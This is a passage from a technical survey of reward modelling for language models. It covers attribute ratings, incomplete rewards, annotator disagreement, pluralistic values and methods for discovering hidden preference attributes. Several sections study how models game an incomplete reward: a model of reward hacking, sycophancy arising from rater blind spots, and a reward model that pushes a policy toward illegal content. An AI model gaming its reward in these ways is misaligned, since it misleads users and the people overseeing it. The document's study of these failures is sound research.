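The code data also resemble the wrong attributes in the image experiment. NVIDIA told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but RM-Bench's coding questions test only correctness. On those questions, the model trained on code scored 65.5%, lower than the model trained on science, which scored 68.5%. The annotators' criteria are sensible for real software, so the lower score may reflect a flaw in the benchmark as much as in the data.

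Two comparisons from 2026 also found little difference between training on attribute ratings and training on overall preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models*, by Wang and colleagues, reports an average score of 66.2 with 569,000 attribute-rated examples and 65.8 with 273,000 pairs labeled with overall preferences. The pairs contain 546,000 responses, so the amount of reading was similar, but the prompts differed and AI produced most of the attribute ratings.

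*Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) compares training image generators on attribute labels and on overall preferences. Using attribute labels raised HPS, an automatic estimate of human preference, from 0.2921 to 0.3039, but hardly changed three similar measures. With half the attribute data, HPS was 0.2917, about the same as with overall preferences. If the overall-preference version used the full dataset, attribute labels would have to cost less than twice as much as overall preferences to give a higher HPS for the same money.

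### When annotators can point to the fault

The strongest result in favour of detail comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Annotators read pairs of long answers to difficult questions about a document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone, probably because annotators spent most of the time reading and thinking.

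The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had written the answers then fixed the disliked passages one at a time. In the earlier diet answer, it might first remove the claim about lemon juice and then the repeated warning. Each version is meant to be better than the one before, so the two form a pair for preference training. The next table shows how people judged the responses of models trained on different kinds of pairs.

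| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Annotators' choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and version with first fault fixed | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and fully rewritten version | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive versions, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The best model leads the one trained on annotators' choices by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Using the extra 9% of annotation time to collect more choices would probably not close that gap. But the 169-point lead is a rough estimate, based on 263 judgements on 40 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points.

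It is also unclear how much the attributes contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the model could have improved its answers without human feedback, or with the highlighted passages but not the ticked reasons. Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment used only one attribute, and locating faults still helped, which suggests the location may matter more than the label. Annotators hardly agreed on exactly which passages to mark, although they didn't have to mark every fault and might have accepted one another's marks as reasonable.

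### Cheap attributes for choosing the questions

Attribute scores can also help a project choose which responses people should compare. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with AI labels for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. The policy still learns from overall preferences.

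For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses, and a small model predicts their attribute scores. The user's past choices narrow the range of weights the user might give each attribute. The method discards any response that another clearly beats under all the remaining weights. The user then compares the pair whose order depends most on which of those weights are right.

Suppose a user's past choices show that their weight on helpfulness is between 0.3 and 0.6. With the scores in the first diet table, the slower plan beats the near-fasting plan and the warning beats the bare refusal at every weight in that range. Only the choice between the warning and the slower plan depends on the exact weight, so that is the pair to ask the user about.

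With the same number of preference questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on pairs chosen using attribute scores won 60.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with 59.0% for ordinary online DPO. Three other ways of choosing pairs from the same kind of scores gave between 58.7% and 59.2%, about the same as ordinary online DPO, so the gain depended on how the scores were used.

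The gain is modest, and no real users took part. Kimi-K3, a language model, played the user and also wrote the criteria for scoring the attributes. Zhang and colleagues found that using more of the five attributes helped, but acknowledge that this may be because the criteria matched Kimi-K3's own preferences. A real user might care about something that none of the five attributes covers.

### When control is the aim

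All these experiments measure mainly overall quality, but a developer may want separate attribute scores. Someone selecting training examples might want responses rated at least 3 for correctness and at most 2 for verbosity, which an overall score can't identify. The safety limits and adjustable weights described earlier also need a separate score for each attribute. It may be reasonable to accept a reward model that is 0.6 points less accurate overall in exchange for that control, provided its attribute outputs measure what their names suggest.

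A developer who cares only about overall quality could run a pilot to find out which attributes are worth paying for. Annotators would give both overall preferences and attribute ratings for a few hundred pairs of responses, and the developer could drop any attribute that doesn't help predict the preferences. A fuller test would train one reward model on overall preferences and another on both kinds of judgement, with fewer pairs for the second so that the annotation time is equal. MultiPref already has both kinds of judgement for more than 5,000 prompts, so researchers could run that test without hiring annotators.

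## What a fixed list of attributes leaves out

A pilot study can show which listed attributes are worth paying annotators to rate, but it can't reveal attributes nobody thought to list, such as the tone of the diet plan.

Training might even make responses worse on attributes missing from the list. If people value more in a response than the listed attributes, improving the listed attributes can lower the others, and nothing else in training protects those others, then beyond some point more training makes responses worse by people's own standards, even while every measured score goes up.

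### A theorem about missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turn this argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and assume that a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. An AI system's reward depends on only $J < L$ of these attributes. The attributes share limited resources, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

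The system keeps changing the state to raise its reward towards the maximum. If it settles, every unlisted attribute ends up at its lowest level. This is because as long as an unlisted attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute and earn more reward.

In the paper's example, a content platform's utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The reward counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. The path in this table is invented but satisfies these constraints.

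| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the platform started with too little revenue and engagement. It peaks when all four attributes are equal and then falls below its starting level, while the reward keeps rising throughout.

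The final loss is small here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, but the theorem is about unlimited losses. Under two conditions, a system that fully optimises any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any given level. The first condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

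Boundedness usually comes from diminishing returns, where each additional unit of a listed attribute adds less utility or uses more resources. Without diminishing returns, the conclusion can fail. For example, if utility is $s_1 + s_2$ and the limit is $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$, moving resources from one attribute to the other leaves the total at 10, and an incomplete reward does no harm. The theorem also doesn't give the point at which harm begins. In the table, the reward rises fivefold before utility starts to fall.

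### Teachers and test scores

Economists had studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best, even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same time.

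Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that in AI too, it may be better not to reward an easily measured outcome if other important outcomes can't be rewarded. A developer who can score completeness but not tone might therefore train less strongly on completeness. In RLHF, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is a high $\beta$, which makes the reward matter less.

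*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economic model to language models. Let $w_i$ be how much people care about attribute $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. A trained model behaves as if a listed attribute had weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$ and an unlisted one only $(1-\lambda) w_i$. Here $\lambda$ measures how far the reward drives the model's behaviour.

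Suppose people care equally about two attributes but the reward includes only one, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With all the $w$ and $r$ values at 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the model puts 80% of its effort into the rewarded attribute, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it puts 99% of its effort there, and total quality is 23% below the best possible.

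Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind always occurs, but they measure it against an ideal allocation of effort, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the result with the starting point. A model that falls short of the ideal can still be much better than it was before training.

### Whether an overall rating covers the rest

Few people would deny that they value more than any short list contains, but one item on the list may cover the rest. An annotator who found a diet plan contemptuous would probably give it a lower rating for helpfulness, even with no separate rating for tone. (Collins and colleagues' attribute models had no overall output to make up for missing attributes.)

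An overall rating also leaves out whatever the instructions tell annotators to ignore, such as safety in Safe RLHF's helpfulness rankings, and whatever annotators don't know, such as that the person asking about weight loss has an eating disorder. Wang and Huang give a similar explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. If raters struggle to distinguish a correct but uncomfortable answer from an incorrect but pleasing one, the reward will favour pleasing answers.

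The interests of people who aren't annotators, such as the low-income students in the college-admissions example, may also be left out. Annotators can react only to differences between the responses they see, which is a serious restriction.

### Attributes that rise together

Improving one attribute can help or hurt another. Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) connects this distinction with the design of AI rewards. Making an answer more accurate usually makes it more trustworthy, even if nobody rewards trustworthiness. Wu and colleagues' experiment had examples of both effects. Without a reward of their own, relevance and factuality fell below their starting levels, but completeness rose slightly.

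Training can also weaken the correlation between attributes that go together in ordinary responses. Helpfulness and correctness are closely correlated in HelpSteer2, but the responses came from models that had not been trained on those ratings. Training a model hard on helpfulness alone favours anything that raises the helpfulness rating, including confident errors that annotators miss.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, all attributes can also improve together while some resources are unused, and they compete only once the limit is reached. For a chatbot, the limit might be the length of answer that a reader will tolerate. A sympathetic opening and a further piece of advice would then compete only when the answer has no room for both.

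### What the KL penalty protects

The KL penalty protects unlisted attributes to some extent, so the weakest premise is that nothing else in training protects them. If a gentle and a contemptuous version of an answer earn exactly the same reward, the best policy keeps them in the same proportions as in the original model.

That protection weakens as soon as the worse version scores slightly higher. Suppose the starting policy gives the gentle version 95% of the time and the contemptuous one 5%, and the contemptuous version scores 0.3 points higher because it is shorter. Under the formula for the best policy, the contemptuous version's share becomes 9% at $\beta = 0.5$, 51% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.05$. A strong penalty limits this increase, but it also limits improvement on the listed attributes.

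Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more selective remedy, which is to hold every unlisted attribute exactly at its starting level. If the reward reflects the person's utility at those levels, any increase in reward also increases that utility. The KL penalty is a crude substitute because it depends on how much the probabilities change, regardless of whether the change affects tone or corrects a mistake. But keeping the unlisted attributes fixed requires some way to monitor them, which the researchers acknowledge is hard when the set is large and unknown.

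### Revising the list

Their other remedy is to change the reward as training goes on. For each attribute they define a *sensitivity*,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the utility gained by spending a little more of the shared resources on that attribute. In the content-platform example it equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the reward lists the right attributes. Once revenue and engagement quality reach 6, their sensitivity is down to 0.08, while that of diversity and well-being is up to 0.13. The designer should now reward diversity and well-being instead.

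Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive raises utility, as long as the system changes little between revisions of the reward and doesn't waste resources. If the system can waste them, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Repeatedly revising the reward reaches the best achievable state when the reward lists the attributes to which utility is most and least sensitive and the system holds all the others still.

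The designer in these proofs always knows which attributes matter most, but real developers mostly find out when something goes wrong, as NVIDIA's researchers did before they chose HelpSteer's attributes. Each revision of the list requires new annotations and more training.

Wang and Huang doubt that revisions can keep up, because each fix tends to create new faults that nobody is monitoring. They expect the problem to grow as models use more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and a pair can fail in ways that checking each tool separately would miss, such as passing one tool's output wrongly to the next. The argument depends on the assumptions that a fixed share of pairs interact and that each interaction needs its own check. But one test of the finished work may catch many of these failures.

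### A survey of what people want from chatbots

A list may seem complete to the people who wrote it but leave out what others value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated this at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and released a dataset called Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for them, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

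Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for story ideas or for help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a dimension of values.

For 70% of the prompts, the researchers used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged each person's scores, excluding choices of the default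 answer.

In all five countries, people's averages clustered around the middle but spread widely in every direction. Some of the spread is probably chance. Each person saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, or seven on each if the researchers divided them equally. Someone choosing among the three selected responses at random would have an expected average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so even people with no relevant preferences would produce a fairly wide cluster. The researchers could check by testing whether each person's choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

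The models varied much less. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly every model scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model outputs, though chance affects this figure too. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese showed the same tendency less strongly, while some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably produce a wider range of values. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may differ.

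The human results barely differed between countries, although the World Values Survey shows large national differences. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts were about everyday matters, while the survey covers topics such as God and abortion. In *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier used people's survey answers to identify which of five countries they came from. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A separate model for each country might help with moral questions, but it would miss most of the variety in what people want from everyday requests such as a wedding toast.

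### Why ordinary comparisons miss broad differences

The similarity between models matters because developers usually sample the responses for annotation from models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, no annotator can choose a religious one, so hiring more annotators won't help.

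The researchers tested this with prompts from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. They built three sets of candidate responses. The first came from repeatedly sampling a single Llama model, and the second consisted of PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For the third, they asked the Llama model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". GPT-4o then simulated an annotator who always favoured one of the four poles, such as traditional values. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices using several methods, including DPO and GRPO.

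With independently sampled responses, whether from one model or 21, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value more strongly than the originals about half the time, which is close to chance. With deliberately varied responses, the fine-tuned models did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Annotator disagreement can't explain the near-chance result, because a single judge with a fixed aim made all the choices. But the same judge also scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a value from deliberately varied responses, but doesn't show that people who hold the value would be satisfied.

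Zhang and colleagues call their remedy *negatively correlated sampling*. Once a set includes one kind of response, it is less likely to include another like it. Just asking for four different responses at once raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60% on average, and the share with at least one survival response from 30% to 53%.

The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinions differ. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

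The method still depends on what the model treats as a difference in values. The model produced variety along the two dimensions without instructions that mentioned them, but the experiments didn't test for other dimensions. Zhang and colleagues also started from four dimensions in earlier research. About 200 people in each country helped check those dimensions in a preliminary study that let them write their own preferred answers, but the researchers accept that they may still have missed other values.

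Agarwal and colleagues start from survey answers, so their data isn't limited by what models offer. Language models turned these answers into about 500,000 artificial comparisons. People in India, Brazil and Japan judged responses from models trained on these comparisons to be more typical of their country's values than responses from other models. But what is typical of a country may not be what a particular user wants.

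Any such project must also decide whose judgements to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) divides a shared feedback budget among different kinds of user according to stated priorities. Without an explicit decision, the people who are easiest to recruit have the most influence.

### How averaging and filtering remove disagreement

Even when annotators see the right responses, a dataset that averages their ratings can hide their disagreements. Suppose six people rate a religious answer to the grieving user from 0 to 4. If three give it 4 and three give it 0, the average is 2, the same as if all six had found it mediocre. A reward model trained on averages can't distinguish an answer that half the raters consider excellent from one that they all consider mediocre.

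Taking the majority vote has a similar effect on comparisons. If 80% of annotators prefer the secular answer, a Bradley-Terry model trained on individual votes learns to score it about 1.4 points higher than the alternative. If the model is trained on the majority vote instead, the secular answer wins every time in the training data, and the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues.

Filtering removes the disagreement altogether. HelpSteer2's filter, for example, would drop the religious answer. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that such filters remove the cases that reveal conflicts of values, so models learn to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. In their pilot with 91 contested or ambiguous prompts, only 13.7% of responses from four models handled the difficulty well, for example by recognising the conflict or asking for missing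 information. The pilot was small and used artificial prompts, and it didn't test whether filtering had caused the failures.

How much real disagreement gets lost depends on how much of the disagreement between annotators is error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank) cites an analysis in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure mistakes. On these figures, more than a fifth of all examples involve disagreement that better annotators wouldn't remove, though some of it comes from unclear prompts rather than different values.

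Xu, Santosh and Plank want developers to publish every annotator's judgement, as NVIDIA later did for HelpSteer2. Users of the data can then decide which judgements to discard. Discarding some is reasonable, since annotators sometimes contradict themselves, but users can't tell from an average whether a disagreement reflects such inconsistency or a real difference in views.

Training methods can force the same loss of information. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned an image generator on criteria chosen by a community. Annotators judged images on several criteria and could also answer "neutral". DPO requires a winner for each pair, so the project had to reduce these answers to a single label. It recorded the neutral answers separately, as a sign that the criteria might need more discussion.

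### Values without a common scale

Even a method that keeps every judgement assumes that each person could rank the responses if asked. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deny this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons. People build their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty or health, so a developer who knows only the preferences can't predict what someone would choose in a new situation. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that even methods meant to respect different values usually treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

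Some values may also be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and cite experiments in which people showed such incomplete preferences.

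A single reward can't represent a case where neither option is better and the two aren't equally good, because if two numbers aren't equal, one is higher. Choices don't reveal such cases either. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that someone who has to pick an option may pick one they don't consider better, and the record looks the same as if they did.

Separate attributes answer part of this objection. A reward vector can show that one answer is better on freedom and the other on security without ranking them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say people first evaluate the options on each value, then weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide. They mention multi-objective reinforcement learning as one way to model this. But a weighted sum with fixed weights sets the trade-off in advance for every prompt and always produces a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also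 doubt that a value like helpfulness is a simple feature to score, since judging it means working out what the other person is trying to achieve.

In practice, though, training has to settle trade-offs somehow. A chatbot asked about emigrating will give some answers more often than others, whether or not anyone has ranked them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward is reasonable in narrow settings such as grocery shopping, travel planning or maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality or correctness against length.

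For broader assistants, they propose training on standards for the role of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that such standards can conflict, with no common scale for weighing them. An assistant may owe its user both frankness and kindness, and a rule requiring both doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

But a developer can sometimes decide what a chatbot should say without deciding which option is better, by rewarding an answer that explains what each country offers and leaves the decision to the user. That doesn't work for every conflict. Somebody has to decide whether the chatbot gives a near-fasting plan to the user who wants to lose ten kilograms in two weeks. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare such cases to a court, which must issue one binding ruling but also publishes the opinions of the judges who disagreed.

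## Finding attributes in ordinary comparisons

A developer who can't list every attribute in advance can instead look for attributes in people's overall preferences, which are more plentiful than attribute ratings. An annotator who picks a gentle diet plan over a contemptuous one reveals something about tone, even if nobody asked about it. A single choice is ambiguous because the plans probably also differ in length and detail. But across thousands of comparisons, similar differences appear in different combinations, so a method might be able to separate them.

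### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, introduce Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs). The method removes the final layer from an existing network, usually a reward model. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$, the remaining network produces an embedding $\phi(x,y)$, which is a list of 2,048 numbers for Gemma-2B. In an ordinary reward model, the final layer's weights $w$ define a direction in embedding space, and a response scores higher the further its embedding lies in that direction.

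DRMs use many directions. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's:

$$z = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l).$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. When the average difference is zero, these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$. Each direction serves as a separate reward. PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so Luo and colleagues used both. In their main experiments, they kept 50 directions and their opposites, giving 100 rewards.

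Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers and that there are four comparisons. Two are between a joking answer and a serious one. One annotator picks the joke, for a difference of (2, 2), and another picks the serious answer, for a difference of (−2, −2). The other two comparisons are between a short answer and a long one, and the annotators again disagree, which gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A single reward learns nothing from these choices because they cancel out. PCA gives

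$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 4, and (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 1. The first separates jokes from serious answers, and the second separates short answers from long ones.

A new user then makes two choices, with differences of (2, 1) and (1, 2). For each direction $j$, the method computes the average Bradley-Terry loss $L_j$ on these choices and sets the weight to

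$$k_j = \frac{e^{-L_j}}{\sum_m e^{-L_m}}.$$

| Direction | Probability of the user's first choice | Probability of the second | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joking | 89% | 89% | 0.46 |
| Serious | 11% | 11% | 0.06 |
| Short | 67% | 33% | 0.24 |
| Long | 33% | 67% | 0.24 |

"Short" and "long" are opposites with equal weights, so they cancel out. The user's reward is therefore about 0.4 times the joking score, and it ignores length. (This leaves out a step that rescales the embeddings.)

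### How well the directions predict preferences

Luo and colleagues extracted directions from 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and others by GPT models. They tested them on five categories from a benchmark called RPR, each with more than 80 pairs of responses. The table gives accuracy with the Gemma-2B reward model. In the last two columns, the method weights 100 directions using five examples from the category.

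| Category | Single output | Best of 100 PCA directions | Random directions, five examples | PCA directions, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 78.2% | 87.1% |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 90.7% | 97.5% |
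| Overall | 71.4% | 73.5% | 84.8% | 90.0% |

The 96.4% for humour should be treated with caution because the researchers used the test pairs to pick the best of 100 directions. Luck could explain only part of this score, since the reported percentages are consistent with a test of 84 pairs, where the best of 100 sets of random guesses would be about 64% correct. The same direction also tied for best on user-friendliness, so calling it a humour direction would be too specific. On the safety part of RewardBench, the best of the 100 scored 74.5%, slightly less than the single output's 75.9%.

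With five examples, random directions achieved about 70% of the PCA directions' improvement over the single output. Much of the gain evidently comes from having examples of what the category rewards, which the single output never gets. PCA mattered more with a Llama reward model, where the better set of random directions scored 87.5% overall and the PCA directions scored 93.1%. PCA therefore finds better directions than chance, but the test doesn't show that they correspond to separate attributes. The method still needs some attribute annotations, though far fewer, because someone has to supply examples from each category.

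### Why PCA finds differences instead of preferences

Luo and colleagues justify PCA by relating it to the Bradley-Terry loss. They add a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights and consider small scores, for which $1-\sigma(s) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 s$. The best weights then satisfy

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[z] - \tfrac14\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w.$$

They assume that the average difference $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is zero and write the constant $-\tfrac14$ as $c$, which gives $\Sigma w = (2\lambda/c)\,w$. This has the same form as the equation for a principal component, but $c$ is negative, so a non-zero solution would need a negative variance, which is impossible. The only solution is $w = 0$, as in the example where the annotators' choices cancelled out. A non-zero average difference is what pulls the weights towards the responses people chose, and assuming that it is zero removes this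 pull.

Luo and colleagues call the relationship "approximate rather than exact", but even that seems to overstate how close it is. PCA hardly uses the annotators' choices, since $zz^\top$ is the same for $z$ and $-z$. If every annotator had made the opposite choice, PCA would have found the same directions. It finds how the responses differ. People's preferences enter through the new user's examples, and also through the network if it is a reward model, because training on comparisons probably makes the differences people care about larger in its embeddings.

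### Learning from raters who disagree

A method can make more use of the choices if it knows which ones came from the same person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give rater $h$ the reward

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{hk}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

All raters share the features $\phi_k$, but each rater $h$ has their own weights $w_{hk}$. The model learns both from ordinary comparisons labeled with anonymous rater IDs. If two raters regularly make opposite choices on similar pairs, the model must learn a feature that they can weight differently to fit both raters' choices. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights.

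The researchers tested this with simulated raters. They defined 13 simple features, such as length and the number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each one. The model was trained only on the raters' choices and learned 32 features of its own. After ten examples from each of 500 new simulated raters, it predicted about 70% of their other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten examples did not improve its predictions, apparently because its original training had ignored who made each choice and so lost the relevant information. The new model assumes that tastes are weighted sums of features, which was exactly true of the simulated raters but may not be true of people.

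The results on real people are less encouraging. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used a similar model but split each person's weights into a part everyone shares and a personal part. On the Community Alignment dataset, the shared part predicted choices with about 67% accuracy, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the personal parts made no reliable difference on PRISM either. For new users, fitting personal weights to five examples lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

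The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. When the researchers planted two groups with opposite tastes in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. So the real data probably contain no personal preferences of that strength and form, although there could be weaker ones. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found a personal preference in the Community Alignment data. Most annotators favoured bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting the weight on only this feature for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised AUC (the probability of ranking a chosen response above a rejected one) by as much as 1.1 points. This may have worked because fitting one weight needs much less data than fitting a whole direction.

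### Features that people can read

Movva and colleagues mainly wanted to describe what a dataset contains. They too start from differences between the embeddings of two responses, but instead of PCA they use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few of its features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strongly active. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its activity. Finally, a regression estimates how each remaining feature affects a response's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

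Across seven datasets, the features captured on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, 60% of the annotators' written explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. By Movva and colleagues' count, the method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that prompts language models to derive written principles from comparisons.

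Developers would want to know about some of the features. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, often because people preferred an unsafe answer. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss elsewhere.

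In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use a language model to propose the attributes. The model reads pairs of options, writes reasons why someone might pick each, and condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named attributes. The researchers then find a direction in the embeddings that matches each attribute. They tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each of whom made 20 choices. Models based on the named attributes predicted held-out choices better than models based on the same number of random directions, by 8.1 points for the dilemmas and 6.8 points for the films.

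They also did better than PCA on the dilemmas and about as well on the films, even though they captured only about half as much of the variation between options. This supports the idea that the largest differences aren't necessarily the ones people care about. The researchers ran no prediction study on chatbot responses, so the evidence doesn't extend to them. The 15 dimensions for those responses covered only 6% of the variation.

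Participants could also correct the model's guesses about their tastes. These corrections improved predictions in three of four tests. In the fourth, on films, they didn't improve predictions, but people still preferred the profile that included them.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that starts from a finished reward model and policies saved at several points during training. It gives a language model the responses whose rewards are hardest to explain and has it propose objectives that describe what is changing. It keeps the objective that best reduces the unexplained reward, then repeats the process. Policies trained on the resulting objectives received more than 90% as much reward from the original model as policies trained on it directly.

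In one test, the reward model was meant to promote helpfulness but also encouraged a policy to discuss illegal acts more freely. Obj-Disco identified this kind of harmful objective in 20 of 34 trials (58.8%), while a version limited to 15 objectives chosen in advance did so in 15 (44.1%). This difference could easily be due to chance. A version limited to three objectives did clearly worse, at 23.5%, so a longer fixed list may provide much of the benefit of an open search.

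### PrefPalette: fixed attributes, learned weights

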